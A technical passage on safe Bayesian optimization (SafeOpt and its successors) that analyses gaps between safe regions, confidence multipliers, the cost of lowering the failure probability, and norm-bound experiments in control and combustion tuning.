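Some controllers also keep an internal state, such as a running estimate of what they cannot measure. In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (2021), Zheng, Tang and Li proved that if this state has as many variables as the system, the stabilizing controllers form at most two regions. If there are two, a change of internal coordinates turns each controller in one region into an equivalent controller in the other.

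A system with one state shows why. Suppose x changes at the rate x + u, so it grows without control. The controller's internal state z changes at the rate az + bx, and its command is u = cz. The system is stable when a is below −1 and the product bc is below a. Since bc must be negative, b and c have opposite signs, so the stable controllers form two regions. Any path between them passes through b = 0 or c = 0, where the controller no longer responds to x and the system is unstable.

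Reversing the signs of b, c and z leaves a controller's commands unchanged for the same measurements. Every controller therefore has an equally good counterpart in the other region, so the separation loss is zero for any reward that depends only on how the system behaves.

If x instead changed at the rate −x + u, the system would be stable on its own, so the search could pass safely through b = 0 and there would be only one region. *Connectivity of the Feasible and Sublevel Sets of Dynamic Output Feedback Control* (2022) covers a stricter safety requirement that also limits how strongly the system may amplify disturbances. There are still at most two regions, again equivalent to each other. In a numerical example with an unstable system, lowering the limit from 50 to 2 shrank the safe set but left it in two parts.

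### Searching for quieter combustion

Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024), in *BOATS*, used SafeOpt to reduce pressure pulsations in gas-turbine combustors, which can damage the machine. They illustrate the risk of starting in the wrong safe region with an invented function of one setting, p, which is safe from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. Starting in the first region, SafeOpt found the best setting there but could not reach the global optimum near p = 14. Lower values of the objective are better, and their formula gives about 101 at the setting SafeOpt found and −156 at the global optimum. The separation loss is about 256, nearly a quarter of the function's range.

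On the real combustor, by contrast, SafeOpt found two areas with low pulsation within 30 rounds. A microphone signal, delayed and multiplied by a gain, drove a loudspeaker that counteracted the pulsations, and SafeOpt tuned the delay and the gain while keeping the loudspeaker's voltage below a limit. The two areas were at delays of around 1.5 and 6 milliseconds, which are roughly one cycle apart, since the pulsation had a frequency of about 200 hertz. Adding a full cycle to the delay gives the loudspeaker signal the same timing relative to the pulsation.

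Dharmaputra and colleagues therefore expected both areas to perform about equally well. By this reasoning, two variants of SafeOpt lost nothing by never finding the second area. The search started from six measured settings, so finding both areas doesn't show that SafeOpt can cross a gap.

### Raising the threshold around four peaks

In *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022) tested two safety thresholds on the same function. They used the two-variable version of Styblinski–Tang, a standard test function, which has four peaks with heights of about 78.3, 64.2, 64.2 and 50.1. The function's value served as both the reward and the safety measure. They set the threshold at the 65th percentile of all values on a 500 by 500 grid in one version and at the 75th in the other.

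The threshold separates two peaks once it is higher than the lowest point on the best route between them. The height of this point, calculated from the function's formula, is about 39.0 between the highest peak and either of its neighbours, and about 24.8 between those neighbours and the lowest peak. The table shows the safe regions as the threshold rises, and the separation loss for a search that starts at one of the lower peaks.

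| Threshold | Safe regions | Loss from the lowest peak | Loss from a middle peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 24.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 24.8 to 39.0 (65th percentile) | 2 | 28.3 | 0 |
| 39.0 to 50.1 (75th percentile) | 4 | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| 50.1 to 64.2 | 3 | peak is unsafe | 14.1 |
| 64.2 to 78.3 | 1 | peak is unsafe | peak is unsafe |

As the safety threshold becomes stricter, the safe set first splits into separate regions, and then whole regions disappear until only the best one remains. A seed that is still safe at the strictest thresholds is therefore already in that region.

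Kim and colleagues compared four Gaussian process methods, including SafeOpt, with two evolutionary algorithms, which create new options by combining and randomly changing earlier ones. One evolutionary algorithm ignored safety, and the other discarded a new option if the closest earlier trial had been unsafe. Each method had 20 runs of 100 trials.

With ten seeds around the lowest peak, no method reached the highest peak at either threshold. Even the algorithm that ignored safety stayed near the lowest peak, so the safety rule was not the only obstacle.

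When the seeds were around one of the middle peaks, there was a safe route to the highest peak at the lower threshold. Only one method, a version of Safe-UCB that certifies options using the Gaussian process alone, found solutions better than the starting peak, and it made many unsafe trials. The higher threshold closed the route, and no method found solutions better than the starting peak.

The evolutionary algorithm that avoided likely violations could find the best region even at the higher threshold when given seeds around both middle peaks, but it made unsafe trials on the way. When Kim and colleagues ended each run at the first failure, this algorithm did very badly because its failures came early.

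SafeOpt made little progress beyond its seeds on this function, with or without a gap. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its Lipschitz constant, which they estimated from the steepest slope anywhere in the search space. Along a single setting, the slope reaches about 170 at the outer edge but is at most about 20 between the peaks, so SafeOpt certified much smaller steps than it needed to. Someone who saw only the final result might have blamed a gap, even at the lower threshold, where SafeOpt had a safe route from the middle peaks.

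### The choice and number of settings

The threshold has a similar effect in Feng and Lavaei's two-gain example. If an engineer requires disturbances to die out at a rate of at least 0.2, the product (k₁ + 0.5)(k₂ + 0.5) must be above 0.16, which leaves two regions separated by a gap from −0.9 to −0.1 along the line k₁ = k₂. If the engineer instead allows disturbances to grow at a rate of up to 0.2, the product only has to be above −0.24, and the two regions merge.

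A designer can also create a gap by fixing a setting. One of Feng and Lavaei's systems has two states and four gains, and its stabilizing gains form one connected region. If the designer fixes the gain k₂₁ at zero, the safe set splits into two parts. With two of the system's coefficients set to 0 and 1, k₁₁ must be negative when k₂₂ is above −1, and positive when k₂₂ is below −1. If the search can change k₂₁ along the way, it can move safely between the two parts.

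Adding a setting can also join separate regions. In the one-state system with two mirrored regions, the command could include a direct term, so that u = cz + dx. With d = −2, the system is stable even when b and c are zero, so the two regions join. Expressing the same settings in other units or coordinates cannot join regions if the change is continuous and reversible.

An extra setting keeps every existing safe route open, provided that the old options remain available at its default value. It can therefore connect separate safe regions, though it may also add new ones. In a second combustor, Dharmaputra and colleagues tuned a voltage and how power was split between two flames. Sending 56% of the power to the second flame was unsafe at 7.75 kilovolts but safe at 9. The search reached the safe combination after testing the middle of the range, where less power went to that flame.

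More settings also make the search harder. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, note that SafeOpt is difficult to apply with more than three settings because it needs a grid. Their method runs SafeOpt along one straight line at a time. It can fail on a U-shaped safe set, even though the set is connected, because a straight line between the two arms leaves the set, whereas SafeOpt can follow the curve from one arm to the other.

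The method works best when the safe set is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two safe options is also safe. A convex set has no gaps, so the separation loss is zero. Limits on weighted sums of the settings, such as a cap on total power, always give a convex safe set.

If the safety function g is also concave, the safety margin along the straight line between two options never falls below the smaller of their two margins. On a continuous range, a search can therefore get from the seed to the best option whenever both have margins above the measurement error ε. A certification loss can then occur only if the seed or the best option has a margin of ε or less.

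Kirschner and colleagues used their approach on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, where operators adjust many settings to increase the energy of X-ray pulses. When they compared safe and unrestricted versions, the safe one kept the pulse energy above its required minimum. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the search had found a higher pulse energy than the previous expert setting had produced. The safety limit also helped the search by excluding poor settings. Nobody mapped the rest of the safe set, so a better region may exist, but the first region contained a useful improvement.

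### Telling a gap from an uncertified passage

A searcher who tries only certified options cannot tell whether the certified set ends at a real gap or at a passage whose margin is too small to measure. As in the impossibility argument, the same measurements can fit both cases. Better measurements may reveal a passage, but they cannot prove there is none, because a passage's margin could always be smaller than the remaining error.

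In the two-gain example, the two regions touch at a single point, k₁ = k₂ = −0.5, where one kind of disturbance neither grows nor dies out. The shortfall of 5.20 is a separation loss if the engineer counts this point as unsafe. Counting it as safe joins the two regions and makes the shortfall a certification loss. In both cases, a safe search from k₁ = k₂ = −2 stops on the same side.

A failed trial would not always settle the question either. If there is only one setting to adjust, a single unsafe option between two safe ones proves that there is a gap. With two or more settings, there may be a way around the unsafe option, so an observer would have to show that unsafe options block every route.

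A simulator can settle it for small problems, because failures there harm nothing. The researcher would need to:

1. Calculate the reward and the safety value of every option on a fine grid, without noise.
2. Start at the seed and repeatedly add neighbouring safe options, which gives the seed's whole safe region.
3. Apply the reachability operator from the same seed, with a realistic measurement error, to find the reachable set.
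4. Find the best safe option on the whole grid, in the seed's region and in the reachable set, and report the separation loss and the certification loss separately.

In the simulated robot-arm task described earlier, a grid search of this kind found two safe regions. Kim and colleagues' grid had 250,000 options, which is manageable for a simple formula. With 40 settings and only ten values for each, a grid would have 10⁴⁰ options. Even a small problem needs a second, finer grid as a check, because a coarse grid can miss thin barriers and narrow passages.

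For larger problems, researchers could search the simulator for safe options from many random starting points, then look for safe paths between the options they find. Finding a safe path proves that two options belong to the same region, but failing to find one does not prove that a gap separates them.

Researchers would have to repeat this for many realistic problems, with the seeds that engineers would use, to estimate how often good solutions are cut off. Existing examples are a poor sample because researchers built many of them to show that gaps can exist. Kim and colleagues call for research into how real safe optimization problems differ from artificial ones like theirs.

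## How the cost grows with the confidence level in theory

With a fixed amount of data, a lower failure probability δ widens the confidence intervals and so can increase the certification loss. How much wider they become depends on the formula for the confidence multiplier β, which researchers have improved considerably since SafeOpt.

### Three formulas for the confidence multiplier

Sui and colleagues took their multiplier from earlier work on optimization without a safety rule. Its square in round t is

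β² = 2B + 300 · γ_t · ln³(t/δ)

Here B is an upper limit on the squared norm of the unknown function, and ln³ is the cube of the natural logarithm. The maximum information gain, γ_t, is the most information about the function that any t trials could provide, measured as the mutual information between the function and the results under the Gaussian process prior. The factor 300 comes from the proof.

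Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that a much smaller multiplier is enough:

β = B + R · √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

In this formula, B limits the norm itself, not its square. R describes the size of the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that the probability of large errors must stay within the exponential bound for Gaussian noise with standard deviation R. The logarithm of 1/δ is no longer cubed before the square root is taken. According to Chowdhury and Gopalan, the interval in round t is narrower by a factor of roughly (ln t)^1.5.

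Both formulas need γ, which is hard to calculate because it is a maximum over all the trials the searcher could have made. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced it with a number that a computer can work out from the trials the searcher did make. If the regression assumes a noise variance of 1, their formula is

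β = B + R · √(ln det(I + K) + 2 ln(1/δ))

K is again the kernel matrix of the past trials, I the identity matrix and det the determinant. Half of ln det(I + K) is the information that these trials gave, so it cannot exceed γ. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives the general version for other noise variances. The searcher can calculate this β only after collecting the data, which is when a safe search needs it to decide what to try next. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) also uses a bound of this kind, because such bounds are typically less conservative than those based on γ.

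The last column of the table shows the multipliers that Fiedler and colleagues calculated for 50 measurements of functions with norm 2 and noise of standard deviation 0.5. The other two columns show the multipliers from the older formulas for the same case, with γ set to 7.4, the information gained from those measurements. The true γ would be at least that high, so the older multipliers would be at least as large as those shown.

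| δ | SafeOpt's formula | Chowdhury and Gopalan | Determinant formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 730 | 4.31 | 4.20 |
| 0.01 | 1,171 | 4.55 | 4.45 |
| 0.001 | 1,677 | 4.77 | 4.67 |
| 0.0001 | 2,240 | 4.97 | 4.88 |

SafeOpt's formula strictly applies only to bounded noise, so its column is only an illustration. Its multiplier is in the hundreds, which would stop almost any search at the seed, and it triples as δ falls from 0.1 to 0.0001. The determinant formula's multiplier rises by only 16% over the same range, because most of it comes from the norm bound and the information term, which do not depend on δ.

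Other settings lead to the same kind of logarithm. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) assume that the reward and safety functions are random draws from known Gaussian processes. For a list of |D| options, they use β² = 2 ln(2|D|t²π²/(6δ)), which divides δ among the two functions, all the options and all the rounds. With 100 options in round 500, β is 6.76 for δ = 0.01 and 7.09 for δ = 0.001. In CoLSAFE-MDP, Murali and colleagues use intervals with one part that depends on how fast safety changes and another that depends on noise. On a map of 1,600 squares, lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the noise part by less than 9% and leaves the other part unchanged.

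### More confidence takes more trials

SafeOpt's theorem promises a nearly optimal reachable solution after t* trials, where t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

t* / (β² · γ) ≥ C₁ · (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε²

with β and γ taken at round t*. |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of options that perfect measurements would let the searcher reach, and C₁ is 8/ln(1 + 1/σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. The bound on the number of trials is therefore proportional to β². If β rises by 16%, as in the last column of the table, the bound rises by about 35%, and by slightly more once the effect of a longer run on β and γ is included.

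The bound is far too loose to predict how many trials a search will need. With 100 reachable options, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a target of ε = 0.1, the formula would give about 6.6 million trials even if β and γ stayed at 4.2 and 7.4 throughout. Amani and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees for all these algorithms have loose constants, so in practice users have to tune the length of the search by experiment.

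The theorem's benchmark does not depend on δ, because the reachable set depends only on the seed, the safety function, L, the threshold and ε. With unlimited trials, a searcher can reach the same ε, and therefore the same guaranteed reward, whether δ is 0.1 or one in a million, but it takes longer with the smaller δ.

With a fixed number of trials, however, the smallest ε that the theorem can guarantee is proportional to β. Lowering δ therefore increases ε and shrinks the reachable set, so the best reachable solution may be worse.

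The method of Amani and colleagues begins with an exploration phase that repeats trials among the seed options. The lower end of the best option's interval can be at most 2βσ(x) below the true value, where σ(x) is the option's posterior standard deviation. If the option has a safety margin of at least ε, the method is sure to certify it once 2βσ(x) is at most ε, or equivalently once the posterior variance is at most ε²/(4β²). The variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so the exploration phase has to last for a time proportional to β²/ε².

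### A gradual loss inside a safe region

The earlier example with two safe regions lets us calculate how much a searcher loses by requiring more confidence. The search starts at x = 2 and can go as far as x = 4 − ε, where the reward is (4 − ε)/8. Suppose the searcher measures each option 25 times, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, and relies on each option's own average instead of a Gaussian process.

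The chance that an average of n measurements is too high by w or more is at most exp(−nw²/(2R²)), where R is 0.5. Setting this equal to δ gives the amount that the searcher must subtract from the average:

w = R · √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) = 0.1 · √(2 ln(1/δ))

For simplicity, suppose every average equals the true value. The searcher doesn't know this and still has to subtract w, so w takes the place of ε. The value of w is 0.303 for δ = 0.01, 0.372 for δ = 0.001 and 0.526 for δ of one in a million. The certification loss is an eighth of w, or 0.038, 0.046 and 0.066 respectively. Making δ ten thousand times smaller therefore lowers the searcher's reward by less than 0.03, on top of the separation loss of 0.5.

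Here δ applies to each option separately. If the searcher wants a total risk of at most 0.01 over ten options, dividing it equally gives 0.001 for each, which raises the half-width from 0.303 to 0.372. The half-width grows slowly with the number of options because it depends on δ through a logarithm. With a thousand options, it would be 0.480.

Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, found a similar gradual loss in a simulated control problem with two state variables. They used 100 observations of a system to estimate the states from which a controller could keep it safe, and compared the result with the true set. They chose β in two ways. In the first, β was the expected size of the model's largest standardized error plus √(2 ln(1/δ)). In the second, they drew 1,000 random functions from the model and set β high enough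 to cover the required share of them.

| δ | β from the formula | Share of safe states found | β from sampling | Share of safe states found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.48 | 69.8% | 4.26 | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 6.45 | 63.0% | 4.73 | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.33 | 54.5% | 5.32 | 70.9% |
| 0.001 | 8.02 | 48.7% | 5.63 | 68.3% |

Some of the loss under the formula was unnecessary. At δ = 0.5, its intervals held with a probability of 0.997 according to the model, because the largest error varies much less than the formula allows. With sampling, the intervals held almost exactly as often as required, and making δ 500 times smaller lost about a tenth of the true safe set. The table describes a single system, which Oh and colleagues picked from three random draws because its safe sets were easy to see in a plot.

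### A sudden loss at a narrow pass

Suppose the hazardous gap in the two-region example is instead a narrow pass, like the earlier corridor but with more margin. The safety margin is 0.35 from x = 3.65 to x = 6.35 and unchanged elsewhere. The separation loss is again zero, and the best option is still x = 8, with a reward of 1.

With δ = 0.01 the half-width is 0.303. That leaves about 0.047 of the margin at each option in the pass, enough to certify the next option 0.047 further on. The search crosses the pass in 58 such steps and continues to x = 8. With δ = 0.001 the half-width is 0.372, which is more than the margin in the pass, so the search stops at x = 3.63.

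| δ | Half-width | Total loss with a gap | Total loss with the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.303 | 0.538 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.372 | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| One in a million | 0.526 | 0.566 | 0.566 |

The searcher's loss jumps from zero to more than half of the best reward when δ falls below 0.0022, the value at which the half-width equals the margin in the pass. Lowering δ further makes little difference. As with any uncertified passage, the searcher cannot determine this threshold in advance.

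Taking more measurements can reopen the pass. At δ = 0.001, increasing the measurements per option from 25 to 29 brings the half-width below 0.35 and removes a loss of 0.55. But the half-width is then 0.345, so each step through the pass covers only about 0.005, and the search needs about 550 steps and 16,000 measurements to get across.

Measuring each option more often and taking longer steps requires far fewer measurements in total. With 63 measurements per option, the half-width is 0.234 and the search crosses in 23 steps, using about 1,450 measurements. This is close to the best choice. In general, the total is smallest when each option is measured about 2.25 times the minimum number of times, which reduces the half-width to two thirds of the margin in the pass. The total is then proportional to ln(1/δ), so reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles it.

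The difference between a risk per option and a risk for the whole run also matters more when the pass is narrow. The successful search at δ = 0.01 measures 65 options on its way to x = 8. Dividing a total δ of 0.01 among those 65 options would widen the half-width to 0.419 and close the pass. But with 50 measurements per option, the searcher could divide the same total among 55 options, with a half-width of 0.293, and get across after measuring 54 of them.

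### What the searcher assumes about the noise

These small costs depend on how rare large errors are. Noise ξ with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with scale R if, for every number s,

E[exp(sξ)] ≤ exp(s²R²/2)

Gaussian noise satisfies this condition, and so does any noise that averages zero and stays between −R and R. The condition makes the chance of a large error fall exponentially, so δ enters the half-width only through its logarithm.

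If the searcher knows only that the noise has a standard deviation of at most σ, the usual tool is Chebyshev's inequality. The chance that an average of n measurements is wrong by w or more is at most σ²/(nw²), which gives a half-width of

w = σ / √(nδ)

With 25 measurements and σ = 0.5, the half-width is 0.1/√δ. At δ = 0.01 it is 1, more than three times the earlier figure, and the search gets only as far as x = 3. At δ = 0.0025 it is 2, the full margin of the seed, so at this δ or any lower one the search cannot certify any new options.

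To get through the pass, the searcher would need 2,041 measurements of each option at δ = 0.001 and two million at δ = 0.000001.

The average itself is partly to blame. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, showed that another way of combining the same measurements almost restores the logarithm, even if nothing but a limit on the variance is known. His estimate θ of the true value is the solution of

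Σ ψ(α(yᵢ − θ)) = 0

where the yᵢ are the measurements. If ψ(u) were simply u, the solution would be the ordinary average. Catoni's ψ grows only logarithmically for large u, so a few extreme measurements cannot pull the estimate far. The number α determines where this damping sets in, and its best value depends on δ. The half-width is then

w = √(2σ² ln(1/δ) / (n − 2 ln(1/δ)))

The table compares the smallest number of measurements per option that makes the half-width less than the 0.35 margin in the pass.

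| δ | Average, sub-Gaussian noise | Catoni's estimate, known variance limit | Average, Chebyshev's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19 | 29 | 205 |
| 0.001 | 29 | 43 | 2,041 |
| One in a million | 57 | 85 | 2,040,817 |

With Catoni's estimate, heavy-tailed noise raises the number of measurements needed at δ = 0.001 by about half instead of seventyfold. The formula works only if n is greater than 2 ln(1/δ), so a searcher who wants a δ of 0.001 needs at least 14 measurements whatever the margin. The searcher must also know an upper limit on the variance. Catoni points out that without this or similar information, nobody can calculate a valid confidence interval from the data.

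SafeOpt cannot use this estimate as it stands. The posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of the results, so a single extreme result can shift it as far as it would shift an ordinary average. The formulas for β avoid this problem by assuming bounded or sub-Gaussian noise.

Fiedler and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong, a risk that δ does not cover. They used a kernel that assumed the functions changed more slowly than they did. For each of 50 functions, they generated 10,000 data sets and counted how often the function left its confidence interval. The rate exceeded δ for 2 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. Lowering δ raised β only from 3.88 to 4.64, which was too little to make up for the wrong kernel.

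They also derived an interval that allows for error in the kernel up to a known limit. It contained every function in every run. Its average width was 95 at δ = 0.1 and 97 at δ = 0.0001, so in this test allowing for a wrong kernel widened the interval far more than allowing for noise did.

### Setting the confidence by simulation

All of these formulas derive an interval from an assumption about the noise by proof. Tokmak and colleagues used simulation instead, which works for any noise the searcher can imitate on a computer. Their method uses the scenario approach, which replaces an unknown random quantity with a finite number of random draws, called scenarios. Before each decision, the algorithm draws m noise values from the assumed distribution and takes the largest absolute value as its limit on the real noise in that round.

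Two probabilities describe how reliable this limit is. The first, ν, is the largest acceptable chance that the real noise exceeds the limit. The second, κ, is the chance that the draws were unusually small and gave a limit that fails more often than ν. For the limit to be that low, all m draws must have fallen below a level that noise exceeds with probability ν, which happens with a probability of at most (1 − ν)^m. With a single safety function, the algorithm therefore needs

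(1 − ν)^m ≤ κ

The table gives the smallest m that satisfies this.

| ν | κ = 0.001 | κ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 6,905 | 13,809 |

Raising confidence in the simulation by making κ a thousand times smaller only doubles the number of scenarios, but making the failure rate ν ten times smaller multiplies it by about ten. The sampling method of Oh and colleagues has the same limitation, since it needs at least 1/δ − 1 random functions.

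To cover the whole run, the algorithm divides κ among the rounds. Round t gets 6κ/(π²t²), so the shares add up to at most κ however long the run lasts. With ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the number of scenarios rises from 71 in the first round to 158 in the hundredth. The algorithm does not divide ν in this way, so at ν = 0.1 the noise could exceed its limit in about 20 of 200 rounds on average.

Extra scenarios take computing time rather than real trials, but they can still make the search more cautious, because the largest draw tends to grow with the number of draws. For Gaussian noise, the typical limit is about 2.6 standard deviations with 66 scenarios, 2.8 with 132 and 3.9 with 6,905. It rises faster for noise with heavier tails. The algorithm combines the limits from all rounds into β, so β keeps growing during the run. Tokmak and colleagues do not prove that the search always finishes. That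 requires β to grow no faster than √t, and they note that some kinds of noise would break this condition. It held in a simulated robot-arm test.

They also compared their algorithm with an ordinary safe search on a problem with heavy-tailed noise that grew with the setting. Only the ordinary search made unsafe trials. But they had given it a noise scale R of 0.00001, while the actual noise at a setting of 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.11. The test therefore shows the danger of badly underestimating the noise more than the danger of heavy tails.

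*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies the scenario approach to whole functions. The method draws random functions that fit the results so far and uses the highest and lowest value at each option as the ends of its interval. It needs no norm bound, but the real function must behave like one of the random draws. With one unknown function and N options, the number of scenarios m must satisfy

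Σ C(m, r) · ν^r · (1 − ν)^(m−r) ≤ κ, summed over r from 0 to 2N − 1

where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m. The sum has 2N terms because the method has to set two ends for each of N intervals.

With 1,000 options, ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, this takes 21,338 scenarios. Lowering κ to one in a million would raise the number to only about 22,100, whereas halving ν would roughly double it. The number of options matters most here, although a finer grid does not make the real trials noisier.

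Most of these scenarios are unnecessary. In the same example, only 41 of the 21,338 functions were the highest or lowest at any option. A refined procedure first draws fewer scenarios, counts how many of them determine the intervals, and then checks whether the draw was large enough for the required ν and κ. It needed 674 scenarios for the final intervals, and 1,877 including earlier attempts. The intervals were also narrower over most of the range, because fewer random functions had widened them.

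The method tuned two settings of a real Furuta pendulum in 20 trials without a failure, again with ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001. Its guarantee holds for each trial separately, not for the whole run.

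## What high confidence has cost in experiments

In theory, how cautious a safe search is depends only slightly on the failure probability δ and much more on the norm bound B, the assumed limit on the unknown function's complexity. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues tested how this caution affects safety and performance. They ran five versions of safe search 10,000 times each on 100 randomly generated functions, for a total of a million runs per version.

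### Five versions of the same search

Each function had one setting, ranging from 0 to 1, and a true norm of 10. The function's value was both the reward and the safety measure. The safety threshold was a fifth of a standard deviation below the function's average, so only part of the range was safe. Each run had 20 trials. Every version used the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant about 10% above the true one.

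One version was SafeOpt with the confidence multiplier β fixed at 2. Three others calculated β from the determinant formula, with δ = 0.01 and a norm bound that was too low (2.5), correct (10) or too high (20). The fifth, LoSBO, certifies options without a norm bound.

In the table, 0% performance means the final option was exactly at the safety threshold, and 100% means it was the best option anywhere.

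| Version | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe trial | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

With the correct norm bound, none of the million runs included an unsafe trial, although δ = 0.01 would have allowed 10,000 runs with one. Performance was 6.3 percentage points lower than with β = 2, and almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling the norm bound lowered performance by another 5.8 points without making the search safer, since there were already no unsafe trials.

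A run that never gets beyond its seed can still return the seed, which may be a fairly good option. This probably explains why performance was as high as 77% with B = 20, even though two thirds of the runs never got beyond their seeds.

In their main comparisons, Fiedler and colleagues drew each seed from the safe stretch around the function's highest point, where every option had a margin of at least 0.02. No gap separated the seed from the best option, so the separation loss was zero. The shortfall from 100% was therefore certification loss, plus ordinary search error from stopping after 20 trials.

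They describe the seeds differently for a separate test on a single function, which produced the two worst-function percentages above zero. Those seeds were random safe options, so a gap may have separated some of them from the best option. But a gap would have the same effect with B = 10 as with B = 20, so it cannot explain the difference between those two versions.

The performance figures include no penalty for failures. If every run with an unsafe trial had scored zero, SafeOpt with β = 2 would still have averaged at least 84.8%, more than the 82.45% it achieved with the correct bound. For a solution that will be used once, the correct bound is the better choice only if a failed run loses more than about 1.6 times the difference between the threshold and the best value. A seizure or a crashed drone could easily be that bad, but a broken drill bit might not be. If many people will use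 the solution, each of them benefits from the better performance, so a failure would have to be correspondingly worse to justify using the correct bound.

### Why most experiments fix the multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its successors that used a theoretically valid β. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2, as did Turchetta and colleagues. Baumann and colleagues used 3 for GoSafe, and Sukhija and colleagues used 4 for GoSafeOpt.

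Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest two reasons in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*: SafeOpt's original formula gives far too large a multiplier, and Chowdhury and Gopalan's is hard to calculate. The determinant formula avoids both problems but still needs a norm bound.

A multiplier of 2 gives roughly 95% confidence for a single option with Gaussian uncertainty, but SafeOpt needs its intervals to hold for all options at once. Fiedler and colleagues tested this with another 100 functions of norm 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the function stayed within two posterior standard deviations of the mean everywhere.

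On average, the function left this interval in 27% of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. With so much variation around that average, at least one function must have left its interval in more than 80% of its data sets.

A function can leave its confidence interval without causing an unsafe trial, for example by rising above the upper end. This helps to explain why only 3.95% of the SafeOpt runs with β = 2 included an unsafe trial. But on one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs did. An engineer tuning a machine faces only one function and cannot know in advance whether unsafe trials will be as likely on that one.

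The version with B = 2.5 had the same problem. Its average failure rate of 0.859% was below the 1% that δ allowed, but SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. On the worst function, the rate was more than 13 times the limit.

An experimenter could raise β until the failures stop, but the safety rule applies from the first trial, so the failures along the way would break it. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt with a fixed β searches cautiously but cannot meet a strict safety requirement. They also warn against treating it as a direct competitor of the versions with valid intervals, because it solves an easier problem.

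### The norm bound matters more than δ

The three versions with a norm bound use a general form of the determinant formula, which Fiedler and colleagues derive from earlier work by Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here λ is the noise variance assumed in the model, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Doubling B from 10 to 20 adds 10 to β. Lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million adds at most 2.2 times R/√λ.

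Fiedler and colleagues describe two noise settings but do not state which one they used for the table of results. The ratio is 0.1 for uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01, and 1 for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The stricter δ would therefore add at most 0.22 with the uniform noise, or 2.2 with the Gaussian noise. The next table shows β after one trial for a prior variance of 1.

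| Norm bound B | δ | β with uniform noise | β with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.01 | 2.87 | 6.22 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 10.37 | 13.72 |
| 10 | One in a million | 10.57 | 15.68 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 20.37 | 23.72 |

With either kind of noise, doubling B would make the search far more cautious than dividing δ by ten thousand.

Many runs never started because a large β makes SafeOpt subtract too much from its estimate of the seed's value before certifying a neighbour. The amount subtracted is β times the posterior standard deviation, which is about 0.1 after one trial at the seed because both settings use λ = 0.01. SafeOpt therefore subtracts about 0.2 with β = 2, but at least 1.0 with B = 10 and at least 2.0 with B = 20. If the seed's estimated margin is smaller than the amount subtracted, SafeOpt cannot certify anything new. Repeated trials at the seed reduce this amount, but even if all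 20 trials were at the seed, it would still be at least 0.22 with B = 10 and 0.45 with B = 20.

A high β may require even more extra trials when there are many settings. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned the six gains of an electric motor's controller in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*. They calculated how many trials are enough to measure a whole safe region to a given accuracy. When noise is negligible, this number grows as β to the power of the number of settings, so with six settings, doubling β multiplies it by about 64. This is a worst-case figure for covering the region evenly, and a real search may need far fewer trials. On the motor, their method never exceeded the hard safety limit.

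### Why nobody knows the right norm bound

The norm works like a measure of energy that is higher for functions that vary rapidly. Mathematicians have several exact formulas for it, but these require the function's true values, and numerical estimates based on them usually give only a lower limit. Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to turn an engineer's knowledge of a machine into an upper limit. A very high guess doesn't solve the problem either, as the results for B = 20 show, and in a real problem the engineer wouldn't know which guesses are very high.

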